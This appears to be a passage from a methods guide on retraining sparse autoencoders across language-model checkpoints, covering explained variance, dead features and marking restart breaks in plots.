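Low explained variance before retraining is not a reason to restart. The frozen SAE for Qwen 1.5 0.5B had explained variance far below zero on the chat model, yet a short retraining repaired it. The comparison in step 5 helps distinguish problems caused by the inherited weights from those caused by a difficult layer. If the cold-started SAE has just as many dead features, as may have happened at layer 11 of Pythia-160M, restarting will not help.

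After a restart, researchers have to match the new features to the old ones, as with any cold start, and should mark the break in any plot that crosses it. They should do the same for individual features that resampling has replaced. Marking these breaks makes the chain of autoencoders easier to interpret because it shows where a feature's meaning may have changed.
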